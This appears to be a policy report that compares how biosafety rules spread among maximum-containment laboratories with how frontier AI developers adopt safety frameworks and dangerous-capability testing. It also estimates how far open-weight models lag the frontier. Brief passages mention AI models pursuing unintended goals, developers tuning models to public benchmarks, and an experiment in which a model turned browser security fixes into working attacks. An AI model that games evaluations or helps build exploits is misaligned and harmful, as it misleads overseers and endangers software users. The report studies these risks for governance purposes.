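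Greg Smith, who worked at the Australian laboratory, attributed its otherwise strong local support to its long record of safe operation. If so, rules that prevent accidents can also protect research, because a laboratory might lose its permission to operate after a serious accident. This argument applies only to rules that improve safety. Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, told Manuel in 2008 that any new regulation should be highly likely to improve safety and should not restrict research unnecessarily.

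### Ranking the mechanisms

The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence, so a low position can mean that nobody has measured the effect.

| Mechanism | Did practice change? | Did it reach the unwilling? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing and inspection | Yes: institutions report incidents and officials refuse access | Yes, if the law covers them | Yes, for over 20 years in the United States |
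| 2. Conditions on money | Yes, when a funder stops projects | Yes, if they need the money | Only while the funding and policy last |
| 3. Foreign partners | Yes, in some laboratories they support | Little evidence | Depends on continued support or local rules |
| 4. WHO evaluations and peer networks | Little direct evidence | No, because they are voluntary | Unclear |
| 5. ISO 35001 certification | Little direct evidence | No, unless a licence requires it | Too recent to tell |

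Licensing ranks first even though nobody has compared accident rates before and after it was introduced. Foreign partnerships rank below funding conditions because they depend on a host that wants help, but they can provide resources that a regulator cannot, such as engineers and experienced teachers. A country could also combine mechanisms, for instance by using foreign trainers to help its laboratory qualify for a licence.

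Inspection, the best-supported mechanism, may be the hardest for a small newcomer to copy. American inspectors gain experience at 230 institutions, only eight of which have BSL-4 laboratories. A participant at the National Academies workshop pointed out that a country with one high-containment laboratory has few places to train an inspector. The country's few experts may also work for the laboratory they would have to inspect.

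International inspectors could fill this gap. WHO already inspects the two laboratories that hold the world's remaining stocks of smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, every two years. King's College London proposed that WHO eventually oversee other high-risk laboratories in a similar way or organise inspections by teams from several countries. Garbuglia and colleagues suggest an independent body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Under either plan, governments would have to admit foreign inspectors, often to laboratories they own.

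## What does the laboratory record predict for AI?

The record of maximum-containment laboratories supports five predictions about which safety practices will spread among AI developers, in what order, and what will make reluctant developers adopt them. The record is a poor guide to speed, because a country needs around a decade to set up its first laboratory, while a later AI developer can match a rival's model within months.

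### Five predictions

1. Later developers will split into some that have most safety practices ready when they need them and some that have almost none. Of the seven countries awaiting their first laboratory in early 2023, four already had most of the biosafety rules on the King's College London scorecard and three had very few. The prediction is wrong if nearly all later developers adopt the practices after a similar delay, or if hardly any adopt them.

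2. Precautions against accidents will spread before precautions against misuse. Host countries scored highest on biosafety, lower on biosecurity and very low on dual-use research. In AI, an accident is harm that nobody intended, for instance because a model pursues a goal its developer did not give it. The prediction is wrong if later developers more often block requests for help with weapons than check whether their own models behave as intended.

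3. More later developers will publish a safety framework than do what it promises. China's health ministry took 21 months to issue detailed procedures under the 2004 laboratory regulations, and the main American funder never implemented the 2024 dual-use policy. The prediction is wrong if developers that publish frameworks generally carry them out.

4. A serious AI accident will lead to binding rules mainly in the country that suffers the harm or the country where the developer is based. China and Singapore passed rules after their own SARS accidents, but most of their neighbours were slow to follow. King's College London found few binding international requirements that could have carried the lessons further. The prediction is wrong if unaffected countries pass similar rules about as quickly.

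5. Reluctant developers will adopt costly safety practices only if a law requires it or someone they depend on makes it a condition. American licensing reached laboratories and people that would not have complied voluntarily, while few laboratories seem to have sought certification under the voluntary standard ISO 35001. The prediction is wrong if developers that had no safety practices adopt them after signing voluntary commitments alone.

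The prediction about a split is weaker than some accounts of the laboratory boom suggest. Gregory Koblentz, a founder of Global BioLabs, told The Washington Post that some countries had built laboratories without local regulations or meaningful oversight (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn*, 2023). But the four better-prepared countries had written their biosafety rules first, so the record does not support predicting that newcomers usually acquire a capability before the rules for it. It also does not support predicting that later developers will have more accidents than pioneers, because experienced laboratories had serious accidents too.

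The evidence for the predictions is uneven. The prediction about accidents and law rests largely on two countries. The prediction about written rules has exceptions, such as Gabon's laboratory, which took security measures that national law did not require. The prediction about reluctant developers omits foreign help because it mostly reached hosts that wanted it and its effects are hard to trace. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted in a fact sheet using 2016 data that no international database tracked countries' promises of biosafety and biosecurity assistance.

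### Differences that slow the spread of AI safety

Long safety lags are more likely in AI because it develops quickly. Singapore's biosafety law took effect about 28 months after the infection that helped prompt it. The Wuhan laboratory took 11 years, or 132 months, from approval to completion. A government that needed 28 months to introduce a rule, and started when the laboratory was approved, would have had the rule in force 104 months before the building was finished.

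AI gives much less warning. Adler (2025) points out in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. With four months' notice, the same rule would arrive 24 months late. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people need no time to catch up, because they can copy the file at almost no cost.

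They also get the capability without the developer's filters, whereas a BSL-4 laboratory is built with airlocks. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, sees no permanent way to limit what such a model will help with.

A new AI capability is also harder to anticipate than a new laboratory. A laboratory takes years to build, which gives regulators and neighbours time to object. A developer can train a model privately and, as Adler warns, use it inside the company without announcing it, so regulators might not know that a safety lag has begun.

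Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Very few maximum-containment laboratories are private, whereas the leading AI developers compete for customers. A company that delays a release to test it more carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stated reason is that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

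Safeguards can also annoy customers. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay against strict limits on biology questions, complains that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model at its release would block questions about personal health or undergraduate coursework. A competitor with looser safeguards could win those users. But a government may find it easier to fine a company than one of its own laboratories. Competition therefore slows voluntary adoption of safeguards, but it need not slow adoption once the law requires them.

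Laboratory staff are often the first people an escaped pathogen infects, so they have a personal reason to be careful. AI engineers do not face a similar immediate danger when they skip a test of a model. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that laboratory researchers generally accept safety procedures because of the risk to themselves, while many AI researchers have opposed safety rules.

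AI developers also face a risk that changes as models improve. A laboratory can check whether its freezer contains Ebola virus, but a developer may be unsure whether its model has become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Tests that a later developer copies from a pioneer may therefore have been designed for weaker models.

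Lists of dangerous pathogens have gaps as well, but they go out of date much more slowly than tests for AI models.

### Differences that speed it up

AI safety methods are easier to copy than those of a laboratory. A large laboratory needs a staff of engineers to keep it safe, whereas a developer can read a rival's safety framework in an afternoon. Anthropic (2026) wants its approach to be "exportable" and has published outlines of its planned filters, monitoring and security measures so that other companies can learn from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023.

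That is good evidence that documents spread quickly, but weaker evidence about practice. Laboratories could also copy ISO 35001, yet many did not seek certification. Later developers also cannot copy a practice that no pioneer has mastered. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that found it is "currently not possible" to secure a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. The precautions for BSL-4 laboratories, by contrast, already existed when most countries built theirs.

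Outsiders can test a released AI model much more easily than they can check the records of a foreign maximum-containment laboratory. After DeepSeek released its rival to o1 in January 2025, Anthropic tested the model and reported that it had few if any safeguards against helping with sensitive questions about bioweapons, though it was not yet very capable in that field. Adler acknowledges that Anthropic had an incentive to criticise a competitor, but anyone who doubted the result could download the model and repeat the test. Outsiders can therefore discover poor safety practices sooner in AI than in laboratories, which gives customers and governments an earlier chance to demand better safeguards.

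The supply of chips could also help safety practices spread faster. Only a few companies make the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models, so a government could allow sales only to developers that accept inspections, much as a research funder attaches conditions to a grant. This would work only if governments set and enforced such conditions. It would do little about people who download a finished model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

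### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

AI researchers looked to biosafety for ideas before today's models existed. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered how researchers could limit the misuse of AI-generated images, audio and text. They listed parts of biosafety that might be worth imitating, including written procedures, training, a safety officer in each laboratory, outside audits, numbered safety levels and an organisation that defines the levels.

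Four years later, Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | What the model can do | Examples of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, as with a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves |
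| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low level of autonomy | Experts try to defeat the safeguards before release, and security is strong enough to stop most thieves who lack a government's resources |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was ready to train an ASL-3 model | Also left undefined |

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the requirements for a model's level. A laboratory that wants to study Ebola virus but has only a BSL-2 room is in a similar position. In many countries, though, a regulator decides whether the laboratory may begin, while Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had met its own requirements.

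Biosafety levels deal mainly with accidents, but the precautions for the similarly named ASL-3 concentrate on theft of the model weights and misuse by customers, which a laboratory would treat as biosecurity. If later developers copy Anthropic, they may adopt precautions against misuse first, whereas laboratories started with precautions against accidents.

Anthropic pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the higher ASLs would cover AI systems that nobody had built. It likened the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Vaniver makes the same criticism in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a LessWrong forum post, but still considers the policy substantially better than developing larger models without one.

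Vaniver also objects to a rule that would have let Anthropic lower a model's level if defences against a threat improved or if the dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Vaniver accepts the first reason, just as a pathogen can move from BSL-4 to BSL-3 once a treatment exists, but thinks a company should not gain from the spread of dangerous information. Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem and did not count information available from other companies' language models.

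A reader of the post who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories thought biosafety levels were a good metaphor, but objected that Anthropic's commitments were voluntary, so policymakers could point to them and appear to have acted. California has since begun to require developers to disclose their safety practices, under a law that *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The law partly answers the objection, although a disclosure requirement is weaker than an inspection.

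The American biosafety levels are advisory, but binding regulations back them up for the most dangerous listed pathogens. Anthropic modeled its safety levels on them, but its levels had no equivalent regulations behind them, and no company could create such regulations alone. Anthropic also wrote its levels itself, whereas a university laboratory follows levels that government agencies have defined.

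Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, because dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It still uses ASLs to describe its current precautions, but now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to set out what a developer should be able to show about the risk. WHO had dropped the numbered levels from its own laboratory manual in 2020, three years before Anthropic adopted numbered levels for AI.

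The newer approach is easier to adapt but harder to inspect. An inspector can check whether a company has installed a listed control, but competent people may disagree about whether a safety argument is strong enough. Anthropic recognises this problem and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge such arguments for all frontier developers.

### How much can one case show?

Singapore's record shows that a country can have biosafety rules before it has a maximum-containment laboratory, and Gabon's shows that a laboratory can operate for years with hardly any. These cases refute the claims that safety rules always arrive late or always arrive in time, but they cannot show how often either happens with other technologies. Even the 27 host countries provide fewer than 27 independent tests, because many of them drew on the same guidance from WHO and the United States.

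*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* concludes that the differences between the two fields are more compelling than the similarities. One commenter replied that a difference matters only if a particular argument depends on it, and the essay's author agreed that careful, limited comparisons can be useful. It is therefore sensible to judge each of the five predictions by whether the differences affect the argument behind it. The prediction about frameworks and practice depends mainly on the fact that documents take less effort to produce than the work they describe, which is true in both fields. The prediction about reluctant developers depends on safety being costly, and competition makes it costlier.

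The prediction that accident precautions will come first is much less certain, because that order may depend on laboratory workers' fear of infection, which has no close equivalent in AI. The prediction that accidents change the law mainly where they happen is also doubtful, because a model can cause harm in many countries on the day of its release.

A successful prediction might also prove less than it seems to, because AI developers have deliberately copied ideas from biosafety and the two fields could look alike for that reason alone. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that a safety practice copied from another field may not be widely used there, or may not do more good than harm.

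Civil aviation would be a useful second case. Aircraft makers and airlines compete for customers, as AI developers do, but they must meet safety standards before they carry passengers. Adler contrasts those requirements with the lack of mandatory testing for frontier AI. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also prefers to compare AI with more familiar technologies, beginning with cars. If new airlines generally reached the required standard before their first flight, and countries changed their rules after accidents abroad, then the slow, local spread of laboratory rules would seem more likely to result from weak international oversight than to reflect a general pattern.

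## How soon do later AI developers reach frontier capabilities?

Later developers now reach frontier capabilities within months. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers test different skills and count from different dates, and because developers may tune their models to well-known tests.

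### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers need a scale that fits both old and new models. A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) can no longer distinguish between the best models once they all score near 100 per cent, so researchers combine several.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with a method from the study of exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, then converts ability into points. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

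Once the models are scored on the same scale, the researcher only has to compare dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

1. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337.
2. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.
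3. The lag is the time between those dates, 64 days.

By 3 December nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. An estimate that counts back from the present day will therefore be longer than one that counts back from a model's release. Moonshot had released the model in October and published the weights later, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Counting from October, Moonshot's own lag was one to two months, shorter than either figure.

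None of these figures measures how long the follower will take to catch up with today's leader. That requires a forecast, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, and nobody could yet measure how long a follower would need to close the 31-point gap.

A small error in a score can also change a lag by months. In May 2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, more than eight months older, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched only GPT-5, and its lag would have been three months longer. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score was 148.4 to 159.3.

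### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has estimated the lag twice on its general index. It has also estimated the lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and then, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from another Chinese company. AISI tested the cyber skills of both models for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

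| Source and date | Follower | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
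| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

The lag depends on the skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability, and AISI's results suggest task length matters too. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

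Some of the disagreement about cyber skills comes from the choice of date. Epoch measures a lag of 6 to 7 months from April, when two closed models passed 160 on its cyber index, to October, when GLM-5.3 scored 160. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, when the model was already available. Its lag at release was therefore less than five months, well within AISI's range.

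The lag also depends on who counts as a follower. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Some followers are American and keep their weights private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026, tied on Epoch's general index with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out only six weeks earlier.

Most estimates describe the best follower, and other developers are further behind. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Raschka put it 175 days behind the frontier, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

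### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that followers catch up twice as fast in each new period of AI development. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each period. For models that reason at length before answering, this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

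The pattern depends heavily on which models and tests Cloutier and colleagues chose. If the agent period starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on those tests, catching up took six months. On Raschka's index, the original DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in 130 days, about half the time Cloutier and colleagues report for the updated version.

Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, but Epoch had revised its scale in between. OpenAI's o3 went from about 144 points to 147 while GPT-5 stayed at about 150, so a 7-point gap in October 2025 was not the same as one in May 2026. Such revisions could easily account for the one-month increase.

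The best evidence of a shrinking lag is in cyber. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It warned that July that open-weight models might not match the large advances two closed models had made in April. By December, however, it found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5's release, so the cyber lag has stayed roughly the same since July even though the frontier moved quickly.

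### Unreleased models

All these estimates count from the date the leader releases a model, but the leader has the capability earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. For Claude Fable 5, they suggest a delay of 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Adding the 114 days gives 289, or more than nine months. But Amazon also had Ergo for some time before releasing it, and this has to come off again:

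true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The true lag between developers is longer than the lag between their public releases only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. This is plausible, since leaders may spend more time on safety testing.

### Tuning to public tests

Developers can also make their lag behind the frontier look shorter by training models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks. V4 Pro was level with models about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

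| Benchmark | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, school mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench, translating programs into another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Only partly exposed | 46% | 79% |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so a faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation. But tuning may not explain all of the difference between public and private tests. Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, which would hide a gap between them even if neither developer had tuned its model to the test.

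A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern across many more models. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This suggests that estimates of two or three months from mostly public tests are too low. Cloutier and colleagues' experience also suggests that test scores can understate the gap. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

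There is a smaller error in the opposite direction. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### How capabilities spread

Followers have far less computing power than leaders, so they must be making up the difference in other ways. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the frontier in June 2026.

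**Published methods.** Followers can begin work from published research before the leader's product exists. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major AI laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer a question. OpenAI had not yet previewed o1, which DeepSeek later matched. Followers can also study a finished product to work out how it was built. The timing fits both explanations but does not show how much DeepSeek relied on either.

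**Training on a leader's outputs.** In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. If true, this shows that people attempt distillation on a large scale, but not how many months it saves them.

Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Cloutier and colleagues mention an exodus from Meta's AI laboratory to Mistral, a French company that released a leading open-weight model in December 2023. This evidence is only anecdotal, since nobody knows how Mistral would have done without those recruits.

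**Cheaper computing.** Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. That is about a 13-fold fall each year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this decline is four times as fast as that for DNA sequencing.

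In individual cases, costs can fall much faster than average. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) cites the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of advanced science, which fell from about $0.30 a question to $0.0004 in under 18 months. That is a roughly 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

These are the costs of running a model, not training one, so they better explain how a capability reaches more users than how a rival develops it. Tabarrok adds that the leaders' models are also getting cheaper, so falling costs don't necessarily help followers overtake them. Open-weight models can still be far cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated cyberattack with Opus 4.5, and estimates that processing the same amount of text with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19.

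Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is about twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March.

Some of the capabilities that spread this way are dangerous. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish security fixes before users receive them. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Large models still need expensive hardware, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

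### Months instead of years

Later AI developers take ten months to reach frontier capabilities, according to the longest of the recent estimates. A new host country needs around a decade to set up a maximum-containment laboratory, and China's first, in Wuhan, came at least 24 years after the first American ones.

AISI regards the AI lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Later developers could use the same months to prepare their safety practices. A practice that takes six months to introduce would be ready in time with a ten-month lag but not with a two-month lag.

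## How soon do later AI developers adopt safety frameworks and testing?

Later developers adopt safety frameworks much more slowly than they match capabilities. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within four months of o1's preview, but it published its first framework on 3 December 2026, 39 months after Anthropic published the first by any company. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs 17 months after Anthropic's. Mistral, the leading European developer, still had no framework in June 2026.

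### From one framework to thirteen

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 16 companies promised at the summit to publish frameworks for severe risks, and that four more joined them later. METR, the non-profit that produced this comparison and tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025, when the list also included Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

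All twelve companies had made the Seoul promise, so 12 of its 20 signatories (60 per cent) had kept this part of it after 19 months. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the other eight. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not write a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

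Excluding the three pioneers, nine of 17 signatories published a framework after making a voluntary promise. This is some evidence against the prediction that reluctant developers act only when a law or someone they depend on requires it. But the prediction concerns practices that demand a lot from developers, and writing a framework takes little effort. Some of the nine may also have been preparing for new rules in California and the European Union.

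At least 13 companies have now published frameworks, including DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Others may have done so during 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers.

Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model as an online service does not include approval to publish its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek may restrict the release of weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. If a rival publishes a dangerous model,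 DeepSeek might then find it easier to justify publishing one too, which is the problem Vaniver saw in Anthropic's first policy.

A company that copies a framework also has to keep up with changes to the original. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. A developer that copied the May 2025 version would have missed the major rewrite of February 2026.

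### Ten developers' safety lags

The table below shows how long after its first frontier-class model, meaning one close to the best available at the time, each developer adopted its first safety framework and first published results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The two lags are listed separately. A plus sign means that the developer had not adopted the practice when last checked, so the lag runs to December 2026 and assumes that nothing has changed since that check.

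| Developer | First frontier-class model | First framework | Lag in months | First published danger tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 | March 2023 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 | March 2024 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | September 2023 | −6 | March 2024 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 | July 2024 | 0 |
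| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | February 2025 (draft) | 0 | August 2025 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | December 2026 | 23 | None by June 2026 | 23+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None by June 2026 | 34+ | None by June 2026 | 34+ |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max, about April 2026 | None by June 2026 | 8+ | None by June 2026 | 8+ |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | None by June 2026 | 6+ | None by June 2026 | 6+ |
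| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None by December 2025 | 5+ | Unclear | – |

The five American developers had frameworks within nine months of reaching the frontier, and three of them published danger tests with the model. Among leading developers outside the United States, only DeepSeek is known to have published a framework, and it took almost two years. Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada have also written frameworks, but neither is a leading developer.

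Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot reached the frontier recently, so their short lags so far do not mean that they are quick to adopt safety practices.

The starting dates are the most debatable part of the table. For the Chinese companies, they depend on how observers received particular models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the release of R1 in January 2025 made the world reconsider how competitive Chinese frontier models were. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at tasks for agents. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day. Alibaba's date is the month when another organisation used a public leaderboard to choose leading companies for a safety review.

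Other reasonable choices would change several lags:

- **Anthropic:** If the clock starts with the original Claude in March 2023, the framework came six months late instead of six months early.
- **xAI:** The framework of February 2025 was a draft. Counting from Grok 3 to the final version in August 2025 gives a lag of six months.
- **DeepSeek:** R1 was not yet very capable at helping with bioweapons, by Anthropic's account. If the danger began only with V4 in spring 2026, the lag is about eight months.
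- **Mistral:** The company may never have had a frontier-class model. It still promised a framework at Seoul, 31 months before December 2026.

OpenAI's nine months without a framework in 2023 probably exposed the public to less danger than the same delay would today, because GPT-4 was much less capable than the models that later developers released in 2026.

### What developers publish about their tests

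The "dangerous capability tests" that companies publish can differ greatly in depth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison, covering the leading models of nine companies. Five of the nine companies had published test results.

Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get help from Claude Opus 4.7 with known weapons. It also gave the model long virology tasks and tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past the suppliers' screening. Anthropic ran some tests on versions trained without the usual refusals, because refusals may keep testers from seeing what a model can do.

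Meta tested its Muse Spark model in a similar way. It rated the model "high risk" without safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. It rated the risk that remained with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta's report shows that a later developer can copy much of the pioneers' method, including testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

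xAI's report on Grok 4.1 relied more on standard question sets. It did not assign the model a risk tier under xAI's own framework, so a reader cannot tell which result would have stopped the release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published no danger tests for their leading models.

Z.ai is a borderline case. It reported in February 2026 that its GLM-5 model had scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. The institute noted the score but considered it unrelated to risk assessment. If the score counted as a danger test result, Z.ai would have published its first one four months before it reached the frontier. Developers can evidently measure a dangerous skill without treating it as a risk, and adding a risk assessment to a score they already have would take little extra work.

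Companies may also test models without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and 22 of those results appeared after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

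The 3.6 per cent figure may make the recent record look worse than it is, because it includes models from years before any company had a safety framework. Counting only each company's best models, and doing the same for American companies, would be more informative. Publishing results after launch is harder to excuse, because nobody outside the company can use them to object to the release. If the company has also published the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

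### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also scored the nine companies' safety practices as a whole. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six fields, though not every expert graded every field. The overall score is the average of the six field grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

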